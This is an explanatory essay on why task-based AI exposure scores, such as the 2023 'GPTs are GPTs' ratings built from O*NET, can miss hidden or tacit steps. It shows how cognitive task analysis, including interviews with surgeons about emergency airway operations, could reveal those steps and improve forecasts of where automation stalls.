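# Using expert cognitive task analysis to forecast where AI automation stalls

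## Why a job description can mislead a forecast

Forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will change work usually start from written lists of job tasks. The standard list is O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes each occupation in short task statements. Researchers rate each statement by whether an AI system could do the task or speed it up, then add up the ratings. Yet automation often stalls, meaning that people keep doing all or part of a task even though an AI system for it is available or already in use. One proposed explanation is that the lists omit essential steps in the work.

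Forecasters can look for those steps with cognitive task analysis (CTA), a family of interview and observation methods for finding the knowledge, cues and decisions that skilled work requires. A cue is something a practitioner notices and uses to judge a situation, such as a change in a baby's colour. If omitted steps explain why automation stalls, doing this analysis in advance should improve the forecasts.

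### One task on the list

Radiologists are doctors who diagnose disease from medical images. O\*NET OnLine's *How do they match* lists one of their tasks as "Perform or interpret the outcomes of diagnostic imaging procedures", followed by the types of scan, from magnetic resonance imaging to ultrasound. The wording is accurate, but it combines two different activities, making an image and interpreting it. It also gives no detail about interpretation, such as which features of an image matter, when a faint shadow deserves a second look, or how sure a radiologist should be before putting a diagnosis in writing.

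The core tasks for radiologists on Irvine Valley College's careers pages include obtaining patients' histories from records, interviews or the referring doctor, and O\*NET OnLine also lists conferring with other medical professionals about diagnoses. These statements leave out how a line in a patient's history changes what the radiologist looks for on the scan. A rater who takes the tasks one at a time could judge that AI can handle both the history and the image without ever considering the step that connects them. The task list gives the rater no way to tell whether AI could do that step.

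Nobody wrote these statements as specifications for a machine, and they are generally vague. *GPTs are GPTs*, the 2023 study behind the most cited forecasts for language models, notes that O\*NET assigns the activity "Execute sales or other financial transactions" both to casino cashiers, who handle cash in person, and to online merchants, who need only a computer. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) calls isolated task descriptions "often semantically underspecified". *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) points out that a task that looks suitable for AI may in practice depend on physical access, real-time interaction or responsibility for the outcome. It therefore attaches six facts about working conditions to each task, including how often people in the occupation talk face to face and how exact they must be. This helps distinguish the cashier from the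 online merchant. But the six facts describe whole occupations, so every task a radiologist does receives the same values, and they don't show what any one task involves.

### A job as a bundle of tasks

Economists had good reasons for dividing jobs into tasks. Older models divided workers into low-skilled and high-skilled without accounting for what either group did. The research group Epoch AI supports the finer view in its review of automation forecasts, noting that technology has transformed the work of secretaries and software engineers without abolishing either occupation. It uses the economist David Autor's definition of a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output", such as moving an object or performing a calculation. An occupation is then a bundle of tasks, some of which it shares with other occupations.

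To make a forecast, the researcher takes the list of tasks, rates each one, and averages the ratings for each occupation. The result depends heavily on how finely the researcher divides the work. According to Epoch AI's review, Frey and Osborne asked AI researchers in 2013 whether 70 whole occupations could be automated, extrapolated to the rest, and estimated that about half of US employment was at high risk. In 2016, Arntz and colleagues looked at tasks within jobs instead and put the share at high risk at 9% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

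The method's best-known results today are exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's listed work AI could do or speed up. These scores measure technical feasibility, not adoption or job loss. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) estimated that around 80% of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed to language models, and about 19% have at least half. They cautioned that task lists might systematically omit skills "tacitly required for competent performance of a job", and that if the breakdown into tasks does not represent how people work, "our exposure analysis would largely be invalidated". In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) found that other researchers and policy analysts often dropped this caveat when they reused the numbers. They also object that a task list captures what can be itemised but loses the "connective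 tissue" between the items.

Omitting one task from a job description can matter more than the task's share of the list suggests. *Who Counts as Exposed?* reports 923 occupations and 18,796 pairings of an occupation with a task in the current O\*NET, or about twenty tasks per occupation. If AI could do all twenty listed tasks of a job, the job would score 100%. Adding one omitted step that AI cannot do would lower the score to 20 out of 21, or 95%, a change most readers would ignore. But in *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2026) model occupations as indivisible bundles of tasks, with no output unless every task is performed. On that assumption, the omitted step means the job needs a person every time, even though the score of 100% suggested that it needed no one.

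The assumption is strong, since firms can and do move steps from one job to another. One step that still needs a person also won't protect everyone who now does the job, because someone who handles only that step can get through many more cases in a day. Autor and Thompson complain that economists "habitually equate" exposure with job loss. In their model, if machines take the tasks that need the most expertise, employment in the occupation rises and wages stagnate or fall. If machines take the simplest tasks, wages rise and employment stagnates or falls. A forecast of where automation stalls therefore doesn't, by itself, predict jobs or pay.

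### What people know and cannot tell

Some steps may be missing from the lists because nobody can write them down. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi began *The Tacit Dimension* with the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that people can pick out a familiar face from a million others but usually cannot explain how. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully put into words, and Polanyi's observation is now called Polanyi's paradox. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of later work on the subject, notes that Polanyi's slogan could mean either that people cannot put their knowledge into words at a given moment or that they never can.

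The paradox was a practical obstacle for early AI, which relied on programmers to write explicit rules. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, describes Polanyi's dictum as a common summary of what held those efforts back, above all in perception. Systems that learn from examples do not need anyone to state the rules. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that a language model drew knowledge from experts' conversations that improved later answers more than the experts' own account of what they knew. The model needed more than a handful of conversations to do this. So AI may be able to do a task that experts cannot explain, at least where they leave a record of their work for a system to learn from.

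The sociologist Harry Collins argues that there are three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words but isn't, because someone is keeping a secret or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins calls it tacit "for no deep reason". Somatic tacit knowledge lies in the body, like balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge lies in the practice of a community. The publisher's summary of Collins's book at Chicago Reference gives as examples the rules of a language and the understanding that gets a cyclist through traffic. Collins believes that people can in principle spell out the relational and somatic kinds but, "as far as we can foresee", not the collective kind. Most skilled work mixes all three. In Collins's example, a machine can take over many of a master baker's movements, but the community judges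 how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable.

The classification helps a forecaster separate weaker evidence of a stall from stronger evidence. Skilled typists slow down when they think about where the keys are. Collins attributes this to human bodies rather than to typing itself, which a machine can do without that difficulty. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that Collins has confused knowledge with the thing known, since a robot that balances a bicycle by formula does not make a human rider's knowledge any less tacit. The objection seems right as philosophy, but a forecaster needs to know about the task rather than the rider, so somatic knowledge is weak evidence of a stall. Collective knowledge looks like better evidence, but the rules of language are a standard example of it, and language models now follow them fluently.

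### Hidden steps and tacit steps

A hidden subtask is a step that competent work requires but the job description omits. It may or may not be tacit, meaning hard for the expert to put into words. For example, a radiologist might always open last year's scan before looking at the new one. The job description doesn't mention this step, but the radiologist would readily mention it if asked. The same radiologist might also sense that a patch of tissue looks wrong some seconds before being able to say why. The job description omits this step too, but the radiologist could only partly explain it if asked.

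Collins observes that relational knowledge is easy to mistake for the deeper kinds because, until somebody makes it explicit, the only way to get it is to spend time with a person who has it. In the 1970s Collins visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. No one succeeded from written sources alone; everyone who built a working laser had learned something essential through personal contact. Collins later came to think that a lot of this knowledge was relational, and that the builders could have written it down had they known what the others lacked.

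A different sort of requirement for the laser was that a certain electrical lead had to be short. Some builders made it short because they were copying a working model, without knowing that the length mattered. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* doubts that this counts as knowledge at all, since nobody had it. No interview would have revealed it, but comparing lasers that worked with lasers that did not might have. This is a reason for CTA to include observation as well as interviews.

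If a job description leaves out a step that workers can easily explain, a developer who hears about it can try to build it into a system. A tacit step is harder to learn about by asking, but a system trained on enough examples may still learn it. Neither kind of step necessarily stalls automation, so an analyst who counted every hidden subtask as a barrier would predict far too many stalls.

### Why a task stalls

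When AI is not used for a task it seems able to do, the job description may have omitted steps, but there are also more ordinary explanations. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of the AI company Anthropic (2026) compared the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues with records of how people use Anthropic's model, Claude. According to the scores, AI could speed up 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but Claude's recorded use covered 33%. Massenkoff and McCrory had not observed Claude authorising drug refills and sending prescription information to pharmacies, a task with the highest possible rating. They suggest limits of the models, legal constraints, the need for particular software, and human verification as general reasons for such gaps. The gap overstates the amount of stalling, because their records leave out use of other companies' systems and some of the gap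 is surely slow adoption. It also does not show which reason applies to which task.

Five causes cover most of the possibilities. They differ in how far they support the claim that forecasts go wrong by overlooking hidden subtasks.

| Cause of the stall | How to recognise it | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI lacks the ability | It fails even with all the information a practitioner has | Only if it fails at a step the list omits |
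| An input is missing | It would succeed with information that practitioners use but nobody records in a form it receives | Usually, because noticing or gathering that information tends to be an unlisted step |
| Checking costs too much | Judging the output takes nearly as much time and skill as doing the work | In part, if the check relies on unlisted judgment |
| Law or liability requires a person | A person must decide or sign, however good the output is | No |
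| The system does not pay | It works, but costs more than it saves | No, unless unlisted steps are what make it expensive |

Legal and cost barriers give the claim little support because they would remain even if a job description listed every subtask. A forecaster finds a signature requirement by reading the regulations, and a poor return by doing the accounts. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) criticise exposure scores for ignoring the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that govern adoption, and Epoch AI makes a similar complaint in its review about costs, incentives and the reorganisation of work. If these omissions are the main problem, forecasters need lawyers and accountants more than they need interviews with experts. Workers' wishes can also slow automation. Lund and colleagues describe an audit of 844 tasks, with 1,500 workers, which identified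 tasks that workers do not want automated even where AI could do them. But these wishes stop an employer only if something backs them, such as a contract or a refusal that makes the system costly to run, and the barrier is then one of law or cost.

An AI system can give a wrong answer because it lacks an input or because it lacks ability, and the two can look identical from outside. A better model may fix a lack of ability within months, but better reasoning won't supply a missing input. Somebody has to install a sensor, change a form or ask the patient. A description of the old job could not have listed checking the AI's output, because AI creates that work, but the checker may rely on the same cues that a cognitive task analysis would have found.

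### Four questions for each field

Hindsight is the main danger in testing the claim. Almost any job includes steps that its description omits, so after a stall it is almost always possible to find an omission to blame. Asking the same four questions about each field of work helps guard against this.

- What was the forecast? An exposure score will do, or a public prediction, provided that it came before the outcome and was definite enough to be wrong.
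- What did practitioners' accounts show? The best evidence is a CTA from before the AI system arrived, because its authors could not have fitted their findings to the stall.
- What happened in use? This calls for a field study, meaning a study of AI in real work by observation, usage records or a trial. A benchmark, which tests a system on set problems, usually hands it the very inputs that may be missing on the job.
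- Which cause fits best? The claim gains support when people still do a step that the list omitted and the practitioners described, and when law and cost do not explain the stall equally well. It loses support when practitioners described a hidden step and AI took over the work regardless.

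## The 2023 exposure scores for language models

Most exposure scores for language models reuse or adapt a method that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. *Who Counts as Exposed?* reports that researchers still relied on the 2023 scores in employment studies in 2026. The method is simple enough to work through by hand, which makes it easy to see where a step gets left out.

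### From a task statement to a label

The 2023 exposure scores are based on a version of O\*NET that held 19,265 task statements for 1,016 occupations. O\*NET also links many tasks to 2,087 "detailed work activities", which are more general descriptions that several occupations can share.

"GPTs are GPTs" counts a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, would cut the time a person needs for it by at least half with no loss of quality. The paper calls this threshold somewhat arbitrary, and the researchers set it high because they expected real savings to fall short of their estimates. Quality counts as equal if a third party, usually whoever receives the work, "would not notice or care" that AI had helped. This test is weak when the recipient knows less than the worker. For example, a doctor who refers a patient for a scan may be unable to tell that the report missed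 a faint shadow.

Raters gave each task one of four labels:

- E0 means no exposure. The model would not halve the time, or it would lower the quality. Tasks that need a lot of human interaction, such as demonstrations in person, also belong here.
- E1 means direct exposure. A chat model alone would halve the time, as it might for translating a text or summarising a document of moderate length.
- E2 means exposure through software. The model alone would not be enough, but it is "easy to imagine" a program built on it that would be, such as one that searches an organisation's records.
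- E3 means that the system would also have to read or create images. The authors count E3 as E2 in all their results.

The worked examples in the raters' instructions show how the method treats expertise. Computer scientists' task of applying theoretical expertise to create new technology gets E1, on the grounds that a model can learn the theory in training. Negotiating a contract gets E2, on the grounds that each side could write down its point of view and a model could then resolve the dispute. This leaves out much of what a negotiator does, such as sensing how far the other side will move. A task can also count as exposed when a person still makes the central decision. Prescribing medication gets E2, although, according to the explanation, a person must still use "their judgment and knowledge to make the final decision".

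### From labels to a score

Eloundou and colleagues combine the labels into three scores for each occupation. In these formulas, E1 and E2 stand for the shares of the occupation's tasks that have each label:

- α = E1, a lower bound
- β = E1 + 0.5 × E2, the main measure
- ζ = E1 + E2, an upper bound

Tasks that O\*NET classes as core to the occupation count twice as much as supplemental ones. To show the arithmetic, the example below uses three of the radiologist's tasks from the previous section and treats them all as core. The labels are illustrative, not the ones the study's raters chose.

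| Radiologist's task | Illustrative label | α | β | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perform or interpret diagnostic imaging | E3, counted as E2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Obtain patients' histories | E2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Confer with other medical professionals about diagnoses | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Occupation's score (average) | | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

If conferring were supplemental, the weights would be 2, 2 and 1, and β would rise to 0.40. How a rater reads the tasks matters more. Performing a scan takes physical equipment, so a rater who focused more on "perform" than on "interpret" could label the first task E0, and β would fall to 0.17. A rater who thought of the patient's history as a document to summarise could label the second task E1, and β would be 0.50. Reasonable readings of the same three statements can therefore give scores that differ by a factor of three. None of the statements separately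 covers the step of connecting the history to the image, so that step isn't labelled or weighted.

The headline figures from the previous section use β, under which 19% of US workers are at or above the halfway mark. In the human ratings, only 3% of workers are above it under α, and up to 49% are under ζ. Most of that range depends on how much credit to give to software that did not yet exist. The average occupation scored 0.14 on α and 0.30 on β in the human ratings, so slightly more than half of the average β score came from E2 tasks. For those tasks, the rater had to imagine a program that would do them. A rater who has never done the work will tend to imagine one that handles the listed steps, so E2 is the label most vulnerable to hidden subtasks.

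Averaging can also hide an occupation's main purpose. The authors note that barbers get fairly high exposure scores because the method ignores how important each task is to the job. Presumably a barber's paperwork counts as much as cutting hair.

### What the raters knew about the jobs

The human raters were the authors and a group of annotators who had already reviewed the output of OpenAI's models. They knew the technology well but knew much less about the occupations. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that the group was "not occupationally diverse" and that good labels would require people who do each job or know its tasks in depth. The annotators mostly rated the general work activities, usually without knowing which occupations an activity belonged to.

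This makes the warning about tacitly required skills more serious. An experienced radiologist could fill in the steps missing from a brief task statement from memory before choosing a label, but a rater from outside the field has only the statement. Later researchers have tried to fix this. For example, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 17,000 evaluations of AI's work on text-based tasks from people who do the relevant jobs.

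GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, also rated every task. Its average ratings were close to the human ones, and the two sets of ratings ranked occupations similarly. Agreement on individual tasks was weaker. Humans and GPT-4 agreed on whether to assign the label E1 for 81% of tasks, but each used it for only about 15% of tasks, and two raters assigning it at random at that rate would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between their E1 ratings was 0.22. Including E2 raised it to 0.65, so humans and GPT-4 agreed more about which tasks AI might someday speed up than about which it could speed up already.

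### What happens when the rater changes

Because a language model can apply the rubric, other researchers can easily repeat the exercise. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the same rubric and tasks to three newer models. Average exposure varied 3.6-fold depending on the model, and agreement on labels was as low as 57%. *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an account from Northwestern University, where two of the authors work, gives the range as 14% to 51% of the average job's tasks. For example, Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 rated them much lower.

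Progress in AI may explain some of this spread. The original GPT-4 was among the models compared, and 14% is also its average for direct exposure in the 2023 study. Given the same instructions, a newer model may well base its ratings on a more capable system, in which case it would be correct to rate more tasks as exposed. But Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 belong to the same generation, so progress cannot explain why their ratings for accountants differ.

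The choice of rater also affects what economists conclude from the scores. Yin and colleagues used each model's ratings in a standard comparison of more and less exposed workers and counties over time. For counties, they found a statistically significant negative effect of AI exposure with one model's ratings and a positive but statistically insignificant effect with another's.

Lund and colleagues report that the models in this experiment disagreed most about supervisors and about occupations that mix mental and physical work, and agreed more about purely physical and purely linguistic work. They take this as early evidence that the method works less well where tacit knowledge, relationships and judgment matter most. That may be right, but the disagreement about mixed occupations has a simpler explanation. If a task is half desk work and half physical work, its label depends on how the rater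 divides the time, even if nothing about the task is tacit. The disagreement about supervisors is harder to explain this way, though their task statements may just be vaguer than most.

Other researchers have found much closer agreement. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores tasks by how well AI could learn them through reinforcement learning, which means practising with feedback. Three models from different companies gave average task scores of 29, 30 and 34 out of 100. The occupation scores also correlated with the 2023 β scores at about 0.91, but the correlation falls to about 0.4 among tasks that the paper's raters judged not to be physical. Some drop is normal when a comparison covers a narrower range of tasks, and the two indexes measure different things. Even so, much of their agreement seems to come from separating physical work, such as roofing, from non-physical work, such as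 accounting. The correlation within non-physical work is the relevant one for forecasts about medicine, law or engineering.

*The Delegation Divide* (2026), an index of how much work people could hand over to AI agents, used two of Anthropic's models to rate every task in the current O\*NET. On a sample of 100 tasks, a second call gave the same answer 95% of the time for one model and 87% for the other. But the headline figure was 35.3% with the first model's ratings and 51.4% with the second's. The second model was consistently more generous, so repeating each model's ratings would neither reveal the gap nor shrink it.

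*AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) averages the scores of eight models, which agreed only moderately on how exposed tasks were. The paper examines the cases of strong disagreement and concludes that the models interpreted the rubric in different but defensible ways. Averaging these interpretations gives a steadier score than using any one of them, but it can't supply facts about the work that the task statement left out.

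The most thorough attempt to update the 2023 scores is *Who Counts as Exposed?*, an open index from November 2026 by Luca Mouchel, Pierre Bouquet and Yossi Sheffi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Seven models rated each task using a rubric rewritten for current AI agents. The researchers also tried giving the models news reports, research abstracts and facts about working conditions. This context mostly changed the overall level of exposure and did little to improve the ranking of tasks. They found that the biggest difference from the 2023 scores was in the credit given to E2 tasks. With E2 tasks at their original weight of one half, the adjusted index counts fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores do, and with a weight of zero it counts more.

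They describe this weight as a choice that cannot be settled with data. That is fair if the question is how much unrealised potential should count as exposure today. A forecaster instead asks whether the software that raters imagined in 2023 arrived and whether it did the task, and both can be checked.

In the same index, each model must split a task into two to five subtasks and base the label on the bottleneck that takes up most of the time. This stops a minor step that AI can speed up from making the whole task look exposed, but it can also hide a short step that is hard to automate. For example, a radiologist may need only a few seconds to decide that a shadow deserves a second look. If the rest of the task is long and easy to automate, those seconds will not affect the label, however important the decision is.

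### The scores as forecasts

Eloundou and colleagues intended their scores to measure feasibility, not to predict adoption or job losses, so a fair first test is whether people use AI for the tasks that scored highly.

The 2023 scores generally match where people now use AI. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) sorts recorded use of Claude by the 2023 labels. The top score went to only about 15% of all tasks, but those tasks account for 68% of use, while tasks with a score of zero account for 3%. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) cites a correlation above 0.7 between the scores and usage of Microsoft's Copilot. These are good results for ratings made by people unfamiliar with most of the jobs. However, they show only where people turn to AI for help, not whether they hand over the whole task.

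The scores do less well at predicting what happens to workers. Frank and colleagues (2025), whose results Lund and colleagues summarise, compared a decade of exposure scores from different research groups. The scores correlated only weakly with one another, some negatively, and none predicted the risk of unemployment well on its own. A weighted combination of five scores did better, explaining 29.8% of the variation in risk between occupations. Adding it to a model that already included education, skills and region explained a further 18 percentage points. The combination gives more weight to the most informative scores, so it needs to be tested on later data before anyone relies on it as a forecast.

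Results can also change as more data come in. Lund and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Jacob Dominski and Yong Suk Lee, which found that more exposed occupations had lost jobs, as some of the first evidence that exposure predicts employment. A revised version with data to June 2026, *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026), no longer finds this. It rates tasks against successive stages of AI, from before chatbots to today's agents, and compares occupations by how far their exposure rose. Over three years, occupations with larger rises did not lose employment overall, but they employed about 8% fewer people under 30 for each 12-point rise in exposure on a 100-point scale.

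That decline came mostly from office and customer service work. Technical occupations, where AI's capabilities advanced most, contributed little to it. Unemployment among young workers in the affected occupations did not rise, which suggests that employers hired fewer of them rather than laying more off. Dominski and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline, and other researchers attribute it to remote work or to trends that began before ChatGPT. Even if AI is the cause, the size of the rise in exposure poorly predicts which occupations shrink.

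In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces official employment projections, published its own exposure ratings, sorting occupations into four groups from low to very high. It combined five existing sources, three estimating what AI could do and two recording how people use Claude and Copilot. According to the bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), the three estimates are based on AI no more capable than that of mid-2023. All five sources treat an occupation as a collection of independent parts and make no allowance for bottlenecks. The bureau adds that its categories are not forecasts of productivity, AI adoption or worker replacement.

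The Bureau of Labor Statistics' own projections support this. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that 206 occupations are in the top exposure group, including customer service representatives and web developers. The bureau expects customer service to lose 141,800 jobs by 2035, a fall of 5%, but web development to grow by nearly 4%. It uses exposure estimates mainly to decide which occupations to study more closely, which seems sensible for such a rough measure. It also interviews experts for its wider research on AI.

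The 2023 scores were never presented as forecasts of job losses, so critics are wrong to blame them for failing to predict those losses. The same defence applies when automation stalls because of law or cost, but not when it stalls because of hidden subtasks. If AI can do only the part of a task that somebody wrote down, a score that rates the whole task as feasible is wrong about feasibility.

### Adding a label for tacit knowledge

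Several newer indexes have a language model rate each task for tacit knowledge or judgment.

Schaal starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often do well at things people find hard, such as advanced mathematics, and struggle with things people do without effort, such as walking through a cluttered room. Schaal uses a model to rate about 19,000 O\*NET tasks for tacit knowledge and three other features, including how much training data exists for them. The resulting index is meant to show which tasks are easiest to automate in principle, regardless of what AI can do now. The results correlate with the 2023 scores at 0.72, which Schaal presents as support for using AI as a rater. But both sets of ratings come from the same task statements, so if a statement leaves out a step, both raters can miss it and still agree.

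Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026), in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, use a more concrete test, based on whether somebody could write a manual for the task. At the second of their five levels, a worker could follow a complete manual. At the third, the manual can give guidelines but the worker must use judgment. At the fourth, the manual's only instruction would be to consult a specialist. They rate physical difficulty and legal or professional restrictions separately, which helps a forecaster distinguish a stall caused by hard judgment from one caused by a licensing rule. By their estimate, about 40% of US working time goes to tasks that have mental demands AI can meet, need no physical work and face no serious restriction. Professional standards, law or the need for a morally responsible person block another 20%.

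Dominski and colleagues break tasks down further, using a language model to divide each one into three to six subtasks, 99,157 in total. Preparing a tax return, for instance, becomes gathering documents, computing income, entering data, reviewing the return, talking to the client and authorising it for submission. Models then give each subtask three ratings, including one for whether people keep an advantage because the work needs physical presence, trust, legal authority or "tacit expert judgment". This rating combines all four reasons, so it can't show whether a subtask needs a person because the judgment is difficult or because the law requires a signature.

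A language model can get a good deal right from a task statement because it was trained on textbooks, case reports and professionals' discussions of their work. It can, for example, correctly rate reading scans as taking more judgment than filing them. It may even list steps that O\*NET omits, as the tax example suggests. This background knowledge gives it an advantage over a human rater who knows nothing about the occupation.

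A language model has the least information about steps that nobody has written about, which are the ones a forecaster most needs to find. The task statement also leaves out local conditions. O\*NET gives kindergarten and elementary school teachers the identical task of involving parent volunteers and older students in children's activities. A model can infer only from the job title that one group of children is younger, and it has no information about what either teacher watches for during the activity. A model might also give high tacit ratings to occupations that people write about with respect. Schaal finds that tasks rated as more tacit tend to belong to better-paid occupations. Better-paid work may really be more tacit, or the ratings may partly reflect how people describe prestigious jobs.

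Even an accurate label shows only how much tacit judgment a task requires. Suppose a model correctly rates reading scans as highly tacit. A forecaster still would not know which step requires the judgment, what the radiologist notices at that step, or whether the AI system receives the same information. Those details determine whether a stall will last. The label could be the same whether the radiologist relies on something visible in the image or on an unrecorded remark from the referring doctor.

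*Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* argues that ratings should rest on outside evidence instead of a model's priors. News stories and research abstracts are the easiest evidence to collect, but they mostly describe what AI systems can do. Practitioners' accounts of difficult cases describe what the work requires, so an analyst could check the labels by comparing the subtasks a model generates for a job with the steps experienced people report.

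## Emergency airway surgery: what experts leave out

Comparing a task list with experts' accounts of their work helps only if those accounts are fairly complete. Surgery is a good place to check this because an operation has a definite sequence of steps, which senior surgeons often have to explain to trainees. One example is the cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation for a patient who cannot breathe and whose airway doctors cannot open any other way. The surgeon cuts through a membrane at the front of the neck and puts a breathing tube into the windpipe. The studies in this section can show what experts' accounts contain but not whether automation stalls, because none of them tested an AI system.

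### An interview about one difficult case

The best-established CTA interview is the critical decision method (CDM), which the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed. It deals with a single incident instead of the job in general. Laura Militello, who joined Klein's company in 1991, describes how it works in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (2026). The interview can take up to two hours and has three parts:

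1. The interviewer asks the practitioner to recall a difficult incident that they handled themselves.
2. Together they put the events in order on a timeline.
3. The interviewer goes back through the timeline and stops wherever the practitioner's view of the situation changed. At each point the interviewer asks what the practitioner noticed, what they made of it and what they did.

Suppose a surgeon recalls a patient with facial injuries whose airway the team could not open through the mouth. The timeline might run from the first failed attempt to the decision to cut into the neck. The interviewer would then ask what persuaded the surgeon that another attempt would take too long. The answer could be a number on a monitor, the look of the swelling or the tone of a colleague's voice. An AI system connected to the monitor would receive only the number.

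People find it easier to describe their judgment in a case they remember than in the abstract. But interviewing people about past cases is hard to learn. According to Militello, new interviewers struggle to find a suitable incident, and they can end up with a jumbled account if they start probing before the timeline is clear.

### Three shorter tools

The US Navy wanted a simpler method that its course designers could use. Militello, Hutton and colleagues developed three tools for this purpose and tried them with fire commanders and with naval technicians who analyse electronic signals for threats. They described the tools in *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology* (1997), and Militello and Hutton published them in a journal the following year.

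The first tool, the task diagram, gives the interviewer an overview in about 20 minutes. The expert divides the task into three to six steps, and the interviewer asks, "Which subtasks require the most expertise?" The limit of six keeps them from discussing too much detail before the interviewer knows which steps need it.

The knowledge audit then explores the difficult steps. Each question covers one aspect of expertise, such as spotting something unusual or improvising when the standard procedure fails. One question is "Are there tricks of the trade that you use?" The interviewer also asks about times when the expert needed experience to avoid being misled by the equipment. That question is especially useful to a forecaster, because an AI system that gets its data from the same equipment could be misled too. After each example, the interviewer asks which cues and strategies the expert used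 and why a novice would find the situation hard.

In the simulation interview, the expert works through a scenario, which can be as simple as a page of text, and lists the main events and decisions. For each one, the interviewer asks what the expert thinks is going on and what information led to that view, then asks, "What errors would an inexperienced person be likely to make?" A fire commander working through a scenario about a fire in an old building listed signs that it might collapse, including cracking walls, groaning floors and metal girders that clicked or popped. Because several experts can work through the same scenario, the interviewer can see where they disagree.

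The analyst combines the results in a table with a row for each difficult judgment. One row from the fire commanders' interviews is about finding victims in a burning building. Experienced firefighters and their partners stop, hold their breath and listen, while novices sometimes mistake the sound of their own breathing for a victim's. A job description that mentioned only searching buildings would leave out this skill.

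The surgical studies used another kind of CTA interview, organised around a procedure. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, asked surgeons about the goal of a cricothyrotomy, the equipment, the reasons for and against doing one, and every action and decision, including the alternatives at each decision. These questions are well suited to finding missing steps, but the CDM is probably better at finding what makes a step difficult.

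### Three surgeons teach a cricothyrotomy

For *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers at the University of Southern California filmed three expert surgeons teaching the operation and transcribed what they said. They then interviewed each surgeon, first letting them describe the procedure without help and then using cognitive task analysis prompts. The researchers also interviewed three other surgeons and drew up a "gold standard" reference list of 46 steps.

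| Kind of step | Steps on the list | Average number omitted while teaching | Share omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Action | 27 | 14 | 51% |
| Decision | 5 | 3.6 | 73% |

Even when the surgeons mentioned an action, they seldom explained how to do it; they did so for 13% of the action steps. For example, a surgeon might tell a trainee to steady the windpipe without explaining how to hold it.

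The surgeons mentioned about 40% of the steps while teaching (the sum of the averages in the table). They described 44% in the unprompted part of the interview, and prompts raised this to 66%, or 31 of the 46 steps.

The surgeons seem to have left out steps because they didn't think of them. When teaching, they may also have skipped details to avoid overloading a beginner, or shown a step without talking, which a transcript would record as an omission. But neither explanation applies to the interview, where they had no trainee and no operation to demonstrate, and they still left out almost as many steps.

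One remedy for the problems with exposure scores is to have people who do the job rate its tasks. This remedy is limited because, on these figures, an expert relying on memory would think of fewer than half the steps.

Experts did much better in the prompted interviews but still left out a third of the list. Interviewing more people should help. If each expert missed a random third of the steps, two experts together would miss a ninth, and three would miss one in 27. The real improvement is likely to be smaller, because surgeons with similar training probably forget some of the same steps.

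The usual explanation for the omissions is that long practice makes a skill automatic. Campbell and colleagues write that automated knowledge "is no longer accessible to conscious processes". That seems too strong for the 11 or so steps that each surgeon added when prompted. The 15 steps that the average surgeon still left out don't show that some knowledge is impossible to put into words, because the researchers built their list from interviews and at least one surgeon must have described each step. The study is good evidence of hidden subtasks, but it can't reveal knowledge that none of the surgeons could express.

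### Other operations

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, had already found a similar pattern in colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera. They filmed three surgeons whom their department regarded as outstanding teachers and told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. The surgeons described 46% to 61% of the essential steps and 25% to 43% of the decisions, such as how hard they could push the instrument without causing harm.

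*The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) compared ways of getting a description from an expert. Ten trauma surgeons explained how to insert a femoral artery shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past a damaged section of the main artery in the thigh. Four relied on memory, five had instruments and visual aids, and one, chosen at random, had a CTA interview. The CTA account was about 70% more complete and accurate than the others. The surgeons who relied on memory left out nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps, while those with instruments gave fuller descriptions.

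CTA's advantage in this comparison depends on one surgeon, who may just have been good at explaining things. An eleventh surgeon approved the final version of the CTA account. If the researchers then used that version as the standard, they were marking the CTA surgeon largely against his or her own answers.

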